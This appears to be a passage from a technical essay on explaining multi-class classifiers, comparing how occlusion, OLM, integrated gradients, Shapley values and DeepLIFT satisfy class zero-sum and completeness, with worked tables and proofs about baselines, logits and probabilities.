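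Harbecke's thesis comes close to the general condition. Harbecke writes that the two axioms contradict each other if the classifier's normalisation "is not set to have a sum of zero". Subtracting $1/N$ from each of the $N$ class probabilities makes them sum to zero and removes the contradiction. With three classes, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 become 0.47, −0.23 and −0.23.

The shift does not fully resolve the problem of undue relevance. A classifier that always returns 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 has shifted outputs of 0.07, −0.03 and −0.03, which its features would still have to share despite having no effect. Subtracting $1/N$ amounts to assuming that a classifier without evidence considers all classes equally likely. This is often false, for instance when one class was much more common in the training data. Subtracting the classifier's own baseline output instead avoids the assumption.

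### Occlusion scores for two interacting features

Occlusion on the three-class example shows what else can prevent the columns from adding up. Subtracting the probabilities with one feature removed from those with both present (0.8, 0.1 and 0.1) gives the scores:

| Occlusion | Class A | Class B | Class C | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Feature 2 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0 |
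| Column total | 0.6 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Change from baseline | 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |

Both rows sum to zero, as they must. But the scores for class A total 0.6, while its probability rose by only 0.4 from the baseline. The extra 0.2 is the interaction, which occlusion counts twice, once for each feature. The differences of −0.1 for B and C have the same cause.

Occlusion therefore fails baseline completeness here. The failure comes from a rule that Harbecke and Alt call Sensitivity-1, under which a feature's score must equal the change in the prediction when that feature is removed. Harbecke remarks that it could also be called the occlusion axiom. Sensitivity-1 fixes the class A scores of features 1 and 2 at 0.3 each, so no method that satisfies it can give them a total of 0.4. Class zero-sum does not cause the failure, since the required totals of 0.4, −0.2 and −0.2 also sum to zero.

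A single score means different things under Sensitivity-1 and baseline completeness. An occlusion score of 0.3, which satisfies Sensitivity-1, means that removing the feature would lower the model's output by 0.3, whatever the other scores are. Under baseline completeness, the scores divide up the total change in output, so an individual score may not match the effect of removing its feature.

### Gradients and independent labels

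Harbecke and Alt claim that gradient methods also satisfy class zero-sum. Their appendix proves the property only for OLM, but it also holds for signed gradients of probabilities, for the same reason that the starting values of softmax-gradient LRP cancel across targets. Multiplying each gradient by the feature's value preserves the cancellation, since the value is the same for every class. In text classifiers, each word is represented by many numbers, and adding up their scores also preserves the cancellation.

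The claim fails for one of the gradient methods in their own experiments. Sensitivity Analysis, as they define it, uses the absolute value of the gradient, and absolute values sum to zero only if every gradient is zero. The failure is clearest with two classes, where the gradients are exact opposites and so have the same absolute value. Sensitivity Analysis therefore gives each word of a film review the same score for "positive" as for "negative", the pattern Harbecke uses to illustrate an unhelpful explanation.

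*From Log-Odds to Shapley Values* (2026) raises a similar concern about naive Bayes classifiers. It advises against summing a variable's absolute Shapley values over the classes, because the sum doesn't show the direction of the variable's effect on each class.

The claim also depends on taking gradients of probabilities. Kim and colleagues describe the original saliency maps for images as gradients of a class's logit, and these need not sum to zero across classes. For feature 1 in the linear layer used to test LRP, the logit gradients are 2, 1 and 1, which sum to 4.

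A different problem arises when several labels can be true at once. A film can be a comedy, a romance and a musical, so a classifier that tags films would normally compute a separate probability for each label, using a sigmoid function to turn each logit into a number between 0 and 1. The total of these probabilities is not fixed. Harbecke mentions that a network's outputs may be "individual probability functions" of this kind instead of one distribution.

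Suppose that the word "wedding" in a plot summary raises the probability of "comedy" from 0.5 to 0.6 and that of "romance" from 0.4 to 0.8, and has no effect on "musical". The occlusion scores are 0.1, 0.4 and 0, and they total 0.5. To make them cancel, one could subtract their mean, which gives −0.07, 0.23 and −0.17. The word would then appear to count against "comedy", although it made that label more likely. Class zero-sum is simply the wrong rule for such a classifier. Harbecke and Alt avoid this case by restricting the axiom to normalised outputs, so it marks a limit of the axiom rather than an error in it. (One can still apply the rule to each label separately, treating "comedy" and "not comedy" as two exclusive classes, but the second score is then just the first with its sign reversed.)

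### What the experiments measured

Harbecke and Alt tested OLM on versions of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, trained for three tasks. In MNLI, the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In SST-2 it decides whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative, and in CoLA whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable. For each sentence, the researchers computed the correlation between OLM's word scores and those of five other methods, and then averaged over the sentences:

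| Correlation with OLM | MNLI | SST-2 | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Unknown-word placeholder | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Sensitivity Analysis | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Gradient times input | −0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

OLM differs from simpler forms of occlusion, which correlate more strongly with each other (0.73 on MNLI) than with OLM. Harbecke and Alt suggest that OLM's low correlations with gradient methods may reflect a problem with using gradients on text, since there are no valid sentences infinitely close to a given one. The correlations are weak evidence for this, because a correlation can't show which of two methods is wrong. OLM's low correlations are also not unusual, since deletion, which does not use gradients, correlates with integrated gradients at only 0.34, 0.37 and 0.18.

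None of these experiments tests class zero-sum, because the researchers scored words only for the correct label, and the axiom concerns a word's scores for all the labels. Harbecke explains that some methods may not distinguish between classes, and that looking at one class removes this effect. This is a reasonable choice for comparing methods. The proof already shows that OLM's scores sum to zero across classes, so no experiment is needed to check that. An experiment could have tested whether people understand a classifier better when they see such scores, but neither the paper nor the thesis includes one.

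Harbecke examined CoLA sentences that the classifier had labelled correctly with a probability of at least 0.9. In the 165 unacceptable sentences, OLM's scores for the correct label summed to 1.89 on average. This is incompatible with any version of completeness on probabilities, because neither a probability nor a change in one can exceed 1. In the 678 acceptable sentences, the average sum was only 0.30.

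The sentence "John paid me against the book" helps explain the high totals. BERT often replaced "paid" with "pushed", "me" with "damages", or "against" with "for", and any one of these changes was enough for the classifier to accept the sentence. Because the error lies in the combination of words, several of them can each get a high score for it, much as both features get the whole interaction in the three-class example.

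Harbecke identifies another cause, specific to OLM. BERT was trained mostly on grammatical text, so its replacements tend to correct ungrammatical sentences and rarely introduce errors into grammatical ones. The resulting sentences therefore don't represent those in CoLA, many of which are deliberately ungrammatical. Deletion has the opposite bias, and finds more relevance in the acceptable sentences because it often makes them ungrammatical.

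### Criticism of the replacement step

Class zero-sum seems to have attracted little discussion under its own name. Later criticism of OLM concerns its use of a language model. *Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) treats OLM and the method of Kim and colleagues as the same idea. It tested the log-odds version on three text datasets and found no evidence that this version explains classifiers better than deleting each word.

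Kim and colleagues reported that their method beat simpler replacements in a test that swaps the highest-scoring words for BERT's suggestions and measures how far the prediction falls. Pham and colleagues reproduced this result, but the method came last when the test deleted the words instead. Each test favoured the explanation method that altered sentences in the same way. Pham and colleagues also removed the top-scoring 10% of words from the training and test sentences and retrained the classifier. Its accuracy fell to 74.6% when the removed words were chosen by deletion and to 76.2% when they were chosen by the BERT-based method, so deletion had found slightly more important words. The five other such comparisons showed no significant difference.

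Their main theoretical objection is that the method gives almost no relevance to predictable words. The reason is visible in OLM's formula, because the original word is itself among the possible replacements. If the language model gives the original word a probability of $q$, that part of the average cancels against the original prediction:

$$r(i,c) = (1-q)\,\bigl[f_c(x) - \bar f_c\bigr]$$

Here $\bar f_c$ is the average prediction over all the other replacements. The term in brackets is at most 1 in absolute value, so the score is at most $1-q$ in absolute value. In "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", BERT gives "hot" a probability of 0.9997, so the OLM score of "hot" must be between $-0.0003$ and $0.0003$ for any classifier and any class.

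Harbecke accepts this consequence. In the thesis, a score measures the information a word adds to its context, and a word that the context makes almost certain adds very little. Pham and colleagues want the score to reflect how much the classifier relies on the word, and a classifier can rely heavily on a predictable word. Such words are common, and BERT guessed the missing word correctly 49% to 65% of the time on their three datasets.

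## Integrated gradients and Shapley values on class probabilities: both sums hold with a baseline

On class probabilities, integrated gradients and Shapley values satisfy both class zero-sum and baseline completeness. Occlusion on class probabilities also satisfies class zero-sum, but it can fail baseline completeness when features interact.

### How integrated gradients works

A gradient measures how fast an output changes when a feature changes very slightly. It can miss a feature's effect completely if the output levels off before the feature reaches its input value. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a one-feature network that returns $1 - \text{ReLU}(1-x)$. Its output rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays at 1. From a baseline of 0 to an input of 2, the output rises by 1, but the gradient at the input is zero.

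Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies the average by the distance that the feature has moved:

$$r_{\text{IG}}(i,c) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_c\bigl(x' + \alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here $\alpha$ is the position on the line, from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the one-feature network, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so its average is 0.5. The feature changes by 2, so its score is $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, which equals the full change in the output.

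With several features, the scores add up to the full change for the following reason:

1. Let $g(\alpha) = f_c(x' + \alpha(x-x'))$ be the output at position $\alpha$. Then $g(0)$ is the baseline output $f_c(x')$, and $g(1)$ is the output $f_c(x)$.
2. As $\alpha$ grows, all the features move at once, each at the constant rate $x_i - x'_i$. By the chain rule, the output changes at the rate

$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f_c\bigl(x' + \alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}$$

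3. Integrate both sides from 0 to 1. The left side becomes $f_c(x) - f_c(x')$ by the fundamental theorem of calculus, and the right side becomes the sum of the scores.

The proof needs an output that is continuous and has a gradient almost everywhere. Networks made of sigmoid, ReLU and pooling layers meet this condition. Decision trees do not, because their output changes in jumps.

### Why the scores cancel across classes

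Nothing in this proof concerns the other classes. For those we can reuse the fact that makes softmax-gradient LRP cancel before clipping, which is that the gradients of the class probabilities sum to zero. This holds at every point on the line, including points that don't correspond to any realistic input. Adding up one feature's scores over the classes therefore gives

$$\sum_c r_{\text{IG}}(i,c) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial}{\partial x_i}\Bigl(\sum_c p_c\Bigr)\, d\alpha = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 0 \, d\alpha = 0$$

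The linear layer on which LRP failed makes a good test. With a baseline that sets both features to 0, integrated gradients on the logits returns the same scores as LRP. On the probabilities, which rise or fall from a third each to 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, it gives:

| Integrated gradients on probabilities | Class A | Class B | Class C | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 0.24 | −0.15 | −0.09 | 0 |
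| Feature 2 | 0.09 | 0.06 | −0.15 | 0 |
| Column total | 0.33 | −0.09 | −0.24 | 0 |

Feature 1 now has negative scores for both B and C, which matches the effect of removing it. But softmax-gradient LRP gave it a positive score for C.

Programs approximate the integral with an average over a limited number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, and they advise developers to check the total and use more points if it is off. The sum across classes doesn't need this check. The gradients cancel across classes at each point, so the scores sum to zero even with a single point, as long as the program uses the same one for every class.

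Completeness can fail badly when the gradient is sampled at a single point. Schut, van Liere and van Leeuwen (2026), in *Monte Carlo Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley (MMBS)*, consider a network that returns $\text{ReLU}(x)$, with a baseline of −2 and an input of 1. If the program happens to sample the midpoint, −0.5, the gradient is zero and so is the feature's score, although the output rises from 0 to 1 between the baseline and the input.

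### Shapley values

Shapley values also satisfy completeness. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that feature is added, taken over all orders of adding features one at a time. In any one order, the changes add up to the total change in output from the baseline to the input, so their averages do too.

Each feature's scores cancel across classes because of two of the axioms that define the Shapley value. The players here are the features, and each class has its own game $v_c$. Additivity means that a player's score in the sum of two games is the sum of its scores in the separate games. The dummy axiom gives a score of zero to a player that never changes the result.

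1. Add the games of all the classes together. Whichever features are present, the probabilities sum to one, so the combined game always returns 1.
2. No feature ever changes this result, so by the dummy axiom every feature scores zero in the combined game.
3. By additivity, a feature's score in the combined game is the sum of its scores for the separate classes. That sum is therefore zero.

This also follows from the Shapley formula, where each bracket becomes 1 − 1 when we sum over the classes. The proof from the axioms is more general because it covers any method with these two properties. Schut and colleagues prove both properties for a family of methods that switch features from the baseline to the input in blocks, in every possible order. Blocks of one feature give the Shapley value, and a single block of all the features gives integrated gradients. Every method in the family therefore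 satisfies class zero-sum on probabilities.

The proof requires the same baseline for every class. Someone who follows the advice to choose a baseline with an output near zero might choose a different one for each class. The column totals would then be close to the class probabilities and sum to nearly one, so the rows could not all sum to zero.

For the made-up classifier with two features and three classes, the Shapley values are:

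| Shapley values | Class A | Class B | Class C | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 0.2 | −0.05 | −0.15 | 0 |
| Feature 2 | 0.2 | −0.15 | −0.05 | 0 |
| Column total | 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Change from baseline | 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |

Take feature 1 and class C. If feature 1 arrives first, the probability of C falls from 0.3 to 0.2. If it arrives second, the probability falls from 0.3 to 0.1. The average of −0.1 and −0.2 is −0.15. (We can't compute integrated gradients for this classifier, because that would require its outputs for feature values between present and absent.)

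Other tables also satisfy both rules. For example, the scores for classes A, B and C could be 0.2, 0 and −0.2 for feature 1, and 0.2, −0.2 and 0 for feature 2. This table is arguably tidier, because feature 1 takes probability only from C and feature 2 only from B, as each does when it is present alone. One might therefore want a method that sets the scores for all the classes together to produce this pattern.

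### A theorem on several outputs

Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction*, prove that no such method can keep all the Shapley axioms. Programs usually compute Shapley values separately for each output of a model, and the researchers asked whether this is merely a convention. They extended the four classical axioms to models with several outputs:

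- **Efficiency:** for each output, the features' scores sum to the total change in that output.
- **Symmetry:** two features that make the same difference to every set of other features get the same scores.
- **Dummy:** a feature that never makes a difference gets zero for every output.
- **Additivity:** the scores for a weighted sum of games are the weighted sum of the scores for each game.

They show that only one method satisfies all four, and that this method applies the ordinary Shapley formula to each output separately.

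Efficiency fixes each column's total, but a method could still raise feature 1's score for class B and lower feature 2's by the same amount for reasons related to class A. The proof has to rule out such transfers.

It does so by breaking the model's outputs into simple parts, each of which affects one output and appears only when a certain set of features is present. In the made-up classifier, the change in class A consists of 0.1 if feature 1 is present, 0.1 if feature 2 is present, and a further 0.2 if both are. The last part works as follows:

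1. If there were a third feature, it would make no difference to this part. By the dummy axiom, it would get zero for all three classes.
2. Features 1 and 2 play the same role, since the 0.2 appears only when both are there. By symmetry, they get the same three scores.
3. By efficiency, their scores must total 0.2 for class A and zero for classes B and C. Each feature therefore gets 0.1 for A and nothing for B or C.

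The other parts work the same way, so a part that concerns class A never produces a score for another class. Any set of outputs is a weighted sum of such parts, and additivity lets us add up their scores. Feature 1 gets 0.1 for A from its own part and 0.1 from the joint part, for a total of 0.2.

The tidier table breaks these rules in class B. Feature 2 alone lowers the probability of B by 0.1, and the two features together lower it by another 0.1. The table attributes all of this second reduction to feature 2, although it depends on both features.

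Applying the theorem to class zero-sum is an inference, because the experiment by Biccari and colleagues does not involve a choice among several classes. If the inference is right, a method can't enforce class zero-sum by moving credit between classes and still keep all four axioms. It doesn't need to for probabilities, because the separately computed scores already sum to zero across classes. Scores for logits generally don't, so a method that enforces class zero-sum would have to explain a different output or give up an axiom.

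Biccari and colleagues say that their theorem is conditional, and that relaxing additivity or requiring the scores to add up to a weighted combination of the outputs may allow scores that mix outputs. They argue for keeping efficiency in its strict form because an explanation should break down the prediction itself rather than a single number derived from it. The theorem doesn't cover integrated gradients, which uses the model's outputs between the baseline and the input as well as its outputs for sets of features.

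The researchers used metabolic and clinical data from 15,931 people to train one neural network that predicts age, a metabolic risk score and sex, and three separate networks that predict one each. For each output, the two approaches ranked the features similarly, with rank correlations between 0.86 and 0.95. The joint network took about 89 seconds to train, compared with 249 for the separate networks. The theorem concerns different ways of explaining the same model, so the similarity between these models isn't evidence for it, and very different Shapley values wouldn't have contradicted it.

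### What the scores leave out

In the made-up classifier, the features account for the rise in the probability of class A from 0.4 at the baseline to 0.8. No feature gets credit for the initial 0.4. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, treats this part as a separate term called the base value. In SHAP, the base value is the model's average prediction, and the feature scores sum to the difference between that average and the model's output for the given input.

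If we add the base values 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 to the table as a third row, the columns sum to the actual probabilities, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The new row sums to one, and each feature's row still sums to zero. The baseline therefore accounts for the total of one that raw completeness would have required from the features.

How much this matters depends on the classifier. Suppose a bank's fraud detector gives the class "legitimate" an average probability of 0.95. For a transaction with a probability of 0.97, the feature scores account only for the 0.02 above that average. To learn why the detector gives most transactions a high probability of being legitimate, someone would have to look at the training data or at the model as a whole.

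Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, write that efficiency can be seen as part of the problem's framing, because the aim is to divide the whole difference between the model's outputs at the input and at the baseline. On this view, the attributions are not meant to explain the baseline's prediction. That is reasonable, but the question being answered then depends on the choice of baseline, and different baselines can give opposite answers.

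### A second baseline

To see how, suppose that feature 1 in the made-up classifier is a body temperature of 38.5 °C, that class A is "infection", and that the baseline so far has used a normal temperature of 37 °C. Now replace the temperature with 40 °C instead, and leave everything about feature 2 as it was. Suppose that the classifier then gives these probabilities:

| Features present | Class A | Class B | Class C |
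|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (40 °C) | 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Feature 1 only (38.5 °C) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Feature 2 only (40 °C) | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Both (38.5 °C) | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The two rows with 38.5 °C are the same as before. The Shapley values have changed:

| Shapley values, second baseline | Class A | Class B | Class C | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | −0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 |
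| Feature 2 | 0.25 | −0.15 | −0.10 | 0 |
| Column total | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |

Feature 1's score for infection has changed from 0.2 to −0.15, and its other two scores have also changed sign. Neither table is wrong, because a temperature of 38.5 °C is evidence for an infection compared with 37 °C and evidence against one compared with 40 °C. A doctor would presumably want the comparison with a normal temperature, but both tables satisfy class zero-sum and completeness, so these rules can't be used to choose between them.

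Averaging over many baselines, such as the people in the training data, avoids relying on a single one. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proves that Shapley values with a set of baselines are the average of the Shapley values for each baseline. Averages of scores that sum to zero also sum to zero, so both rules still hold, with the average prediction across the baselines as the new starting point. But averaging can hide effects that point in opposite directions. With equal weight on the two baselines here, the temperature's score for infection would be only 0.025.

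*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) points out that if the single baseline is an average person, someone of exactly average height and weight gets a score of zero for both features, however much the model relies on them. A baseline of all zeros can be worse, because zero may be an arbitrary value for a feature.

Another option is to average only over cases that resemble the input in the features that are present. This avoids implausible combinations of values, and the scores still sum to zero across classes because the probabilities averaged over the same cases sum to one. However, Sundararajan and Najmi show that this method can give large scores to features that the model never uses. In one of their examples, a model ignores feature $x$ and returns the square of feature $y$. Both features equal 5 only in the same rare case, where knowing one reveals the other,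 so they get equal scores there. They found the same problem in a linear model of diabetes, where the method gave non-zero scores to seven features that the model did not use. A single baseline gave all seven a score of zero.

Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that the uniqueness of the Shapley value means little in practice, because the axioms determine how to divide up a given game but there are many ways to turn a model into a game. The theorem of Biccari and colleagues has the same limitation, since it determines the scores for each class only once someone has decided what it means for a feature to be absent.

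With many classes, the choice of baseline can still change how the total score is divided among the pixels, even when it barely changes the total. Schut and colleagues note that a network with ImageNet's 1,000 classes is likely to give almost every class a probability near zero on any baseline, so the scores for the target class add up to nearly its full probability. They tested this on a photograph of a toucan with five baselines: black, white, the average colour, random noise and a blurred copy of the photograph. The network gave "toucan" a probability below 0.5% on all of them, yet the maps for integrated gradients and for their approximation to Shapley values looked different for each baseline.

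They also compared baselines with a deletion test on about 1,000 images. The test replaces pixels with baseline values, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and averages the class's probability along the way. A lower average is better. Scores computed with a black baseline averaged 0.011 when the test turned pixels black and 0.183 when it turned them white. With a white baseline, the averages were 0.172 and 0.011. The test therefore can't show which baseline is right, because results are better when the scores and the test use the same baseline. Pham and colleagues found the same pattern when replacing words.

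### When probabilities saturate

Another objection concerns the use of probabilities at all. Near zero and one, a probability can barely move, so even strong evidence has little effect on it. Suppose that a feature multiplies the odds of class A by 20, and that it is the only feature that differs from the baseline, so that its score is simply the change in probability:

| Probability of A at the baseline | Probability of A on the input | Score |
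|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.952 | 0.452 |
| 0.98 | 0.999 | 0.019 |
| 0.001 | 0.020 | 0.019 |

The evidence is equally strong in all three cases, but the score is more than twenty times larger in the first. The last case could be a serious problem in medicine. A symptom that raises the probability of a rare disease from 0.1% to 2% may be a good reason to order a test, but its score would be easy to overlook next to scores of 0.2 or 0.3 for common conditions.

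Integrated gradients solves only part of this problem. If the output levels off between the baseline and the input, as in the network that returns $1 - \text{ReLU}(1-x)$, the method still counts the earlier rise. But if the probability is already close to one at the baseline, there is little rise to count. Shapley values have a similar weakness. When other features can bring the probability close to one by themselves, the remaining feature adds almost nothing in every order where those features come first.

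The score of 0.019 in the second and third cases correctly measures how much the probability changed, but it is misleading as a measure of how strongly a feature counts as evidence. A natural response is to explain the logits instead, since they have no upper or lower limit. Additive evidence then gets the same score wherever the baseline is, but the scores no longer automatically sum to zero across classes.

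## DeepLIFT and multi-class additive models: subtracting the mean across classes

Attribution methods that explain logits avoid the saturation of probabilities, but they can give a feature a positive score for every class. DeepLIFT addresses both problems by explaining the logits and then subtracting each feature's mean score across the classes from its score for each class. Researchers working on additive models later reached almost the same correction for different reasons.

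### Why DeepLIFT explains logits

DeepLIFT passes scores backwards through a network, as LRP does, but it satisfies baseline completeness instead of raw completeness. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives different rules for the linear and nonlinear parts of the network. In a linear layer, each input gets its weight times its difference from its baseline value. At a nonlinear function such as ReLU, the simpler of the two rules for this case multiplies the scores by the change in the function's output divided by the change in its input.

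For example, a network might return $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1 for both features. Between the baseline and the input, the value entering the ReLU falls from 1 to −1 and the value leaving it falls from 1 to 0, so the ratio of the second change to the first is 0.5. Each feature changes the entering value by −1, so it contributes −0.5 to the change in the ReLU's output and 0.5 to the rise in the network's output. Occlusion and gradients would both give the features zero, because the network's output stays at 1 if either feature is removed or changes slightly.

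Using a baseline therefore solves the problem of saturation inside the network, but not of saturation in the final sigmoid or softmax. Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate this with a sigmoid applied to the logit $x_1 + x_2$. With both features at a baseline of 0, the probability is 0.5, so it can rise by at most 0.5:

| Input | Probability | Scores on the probability | Scores on the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
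| $x_1 = 50$, $x_2 = 0$ | Almost 1 | 0.5 and 0 | 50 and 0 |
| $x_1 = 100$, $x_2 = 100$ | Almost 1 | 0.25 and 0.25 | 100 and 100 |

Feature 1 contributes twice as much to the logit in the second case, but its score for the probability is only half as large. This happens because completeness requires the two features' scores to sum to the 0.5 rise in probability. Shrikumar and colleagues avoid the problem by computing scores for the logit instead.

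Researchers still often choose logits. For example, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) draws graphs of how components inside a language model lead to its next word. The graphs end at the logits of possible next words or word fragments. The method holds the model's attention patterns and normalisation factors fixed, so that the direct effects between components are linear and can be added up.

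Experiments haven't settled whether it is better to explain logits or probabilities. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that methods like integrated gradients did better on logits, while methods based on class activation maps, which combine the feature maps of a convolutional network, did better on probabilities. Results for plain gradient methods varied considerably.

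### Different logits, same predictions

The disadvantage of logits is that a classifier's predictions do not determine them. Let $g(x)$ be any function of the input, and add it to every logit. The softmax then gives

$$\frac{e^{z_c + g(x)}}{\sum_k e^{z_k + g(x)}} = \frac{e^{g(x)}\, e^{z_c}}{e^{g(x)} \sum_k e^{z_k}} = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}} = p_c$$

The probabilities are the same for every input, but the logits and their gradients can be completely different. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, conclude that individual logits and their gradients are meaningless on their own. They add that the training loss doesn't change either, so training on it alone doesn't favor one $g$ over another.

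One example was adding 10 to feature 1's weights in the linear layer with logits of 3, 2 and 1. The added function can even involve a feature that the layer had ignored. If we add $4x_3$ to every logit, where $x_3$ is a third feature with the value 1, feature 3 gets a score of 4 for every class even though it doesn't affect any prediction.

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes a version of VGG19, an image network trained on ImageNet, whose logits were altered without changing its probabilities. Heatmaps based on the altered logits highlighted the upper left corner of the picture and tended to look the same regardless of the image's class. Heatmaps based on the probabilities did not change. An ordinary network is unlikely to be this misleading, but the example shows that we can't rule it out from a classifier's predictions.

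The choice of $g$ can also affect the results of deletion tests. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend measuring the fall in probability or accuracy instead of the fall in a logit, which may reflect something other than the classifier's decision.

Adding $g$ does not change the differences between logits, so a score that depends only on these differences is safe from the problem.

### Subtracting the mean

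*Not Just a Black Box* made this correction in the weights of the last layer. If $w_{jc}$ is the weight from neuron $j$ to the logit of class $c$, and there are $N$ classes, the corrected weight is

$$\bar w_{jc} = w_{jc} - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k} w_{jk}$$

The 2017 paper instead corrects the finished scores:

$$r'(i,c) = r(i,c) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k} r(i,k)$$

For DeepLIFT, the two versions give the same result. A feature's score for a class is a sum over the neurons in the last hidden layer, and each neuron's term is proportional to its weight to that class, so averaging the scores over the classes is the same as averaging the weights. The 2017 version is more widely useful because it works on the logit scores of any method without changing the network.

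Both papers justify the subtraction by noting that it doesn't change the softmax output, and neither mentions a rule about sums across classes. But the corrected scores satisfy class zero-sum, an axiom that Harbecke and Alt named four years later, and they are also complete for a different output. The proof assumes that the original scores satisfy baseline completeness for the logits.

1. Add up one feature's corrected scores over the classes. The subtracted mean appears $N$ times, so

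$$\sum_c r'(i,c) = \sum_c r(i,c) - N \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_k r(i,k) = 0$$

2. Add up one class's corrected scores over the features. By baseline completeness, the original scores for class $c$ sum to $z_c(x) - z_c(x')$, so

$$\sum_i r'(i,c) = \bigl[z_c(x) - z_c(x')\bigr] - \frac{1}{N}\sum_k \bigl[z_k(x) - z_k(x')\bigr]$$

3. The mean of the changes is the change in the mean logit $\bar z$. Rearranging gives

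$$\sum_i r'(i,c) = \bigl[z_c(x) - \bar z(x)\bigr] - \bigl[z_c(x') - \bar z(x')\bigr]$$

The right side of step 3 is the change in the centred logit, so the corrected scores sum to zero across classes and satisfy baseline completeness for centred logits.

For the linear layer, with a baseline of 0 for both features, the centred scores are:

| Centred logit scores | Class A | Class B | Class C | Row total |
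|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 2/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 | 0 |
| Feature 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | −2/3 | 0 |
| Column total (centred logit) | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

These scores have the same signs as those of integrated gradients on the probabilities. In particular, feature 1 now counts against both B and C. The scores for the altered versions of the layer are also the same, and the previously ignored feature 3 gets zero for every class.

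Subtracting the score for class A instead of the mean, for example, would also remove the effect of the added function $g$, leaving feature 1 with scores of 0, −1 and −1. But only subtracting the mean makes a feature's scores sum to zero, because subtracting $s$ from each of its $N$ scores reduces their total by $Ns$.

For Shapley values and integrated gradients, centring the scores gives the same result as explaining the centred logits, because each method's scores for a sum of outputs equal the sum of its scores for the individual outputs. Centred Shapley values therefore satisfy all four axioms in the theorem of Biccari and colleagues when the centred logits are taken as the outputs.

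The main DeepLIFT experiments provide little evidence on whether centring helps. In one, Shrikumar and colleagues tried to turn one handwritten digit into another by erasing pixels. They ranked the pixels by the score for the original digit minus the score for the target digit, and erased up to 157 of them, a fifth of the image. DeepLIFT with its more elaborate rule for nonlinear functions did better than the gradient methods, but the class mean cancels in the difference between two scores, so the ranking would have been the same without centring. The other experiment used DNA sequences with three separate yes-or-no labels, which don't need a softmax.

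### When a centred score has the wrong sign

A positive centred score doesn't guarantee that the feature makes the class more probable. Consider a yes-or-no feature that raises the logit of A by 2, raises that of B by 1 and lowers that of C by 3. These changes already sum to zero, so they are also the centred scores. The effect on the probabilities depends on where they start:

| | Class A | Class B | Class C |
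|---|---|---|---|
| Centred score | 2 | 1 | −3 |
| First input, without the feature | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| First input, with the feature | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.005 |
| Second input, without the feature | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Second input, with the feature | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

On the first input, the feature makes B less probable, although its score for B is positive. On the second, it makes B five times as probable.

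The reason is that centring compares B with the plain average of all the classes, while the softmax gives more weight to probable classes. For a very small change in a feature,

$$\frac{\partial \log p_c}{\partial x_i} = \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x_i} - \sum_k p_k \frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x_i}$$

A class becomes more probable when its logit rises faster than the probability-weighted average of all the classes' logits. On the first input, A soon dominates that average, and B's logit doesn't rise as fast as the average. On the second, C dominates the average at first, and C's logit is falling.

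One could also use the logarithm of the probability as the output. Its gradient always has the right sign for a small change, and it does not depend on $g$, but a feature's scores would generally not sum to zero across classes. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023), which argues for explaining probabilities, reports preliminary tests with this output. With few exceptions, the heatmaps looked the same as those for plain probabilities. This isn't surprising for methods that use the gradient at a single point, because the gradient of $\log p_c$ is the gradient of $p_c$ divided by $p_c$, which changes only the scale of the map for a given image and class.

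On the logit scale, then, scores that sum to zero across classes can have the wrong signs. Only subtracting the mean makes them sum to zero, but on the first input this gives B the wrong sign. Occlusion on probabilities avoids this problem because its scores are the actual changes in probability.

### Multi-class additive models

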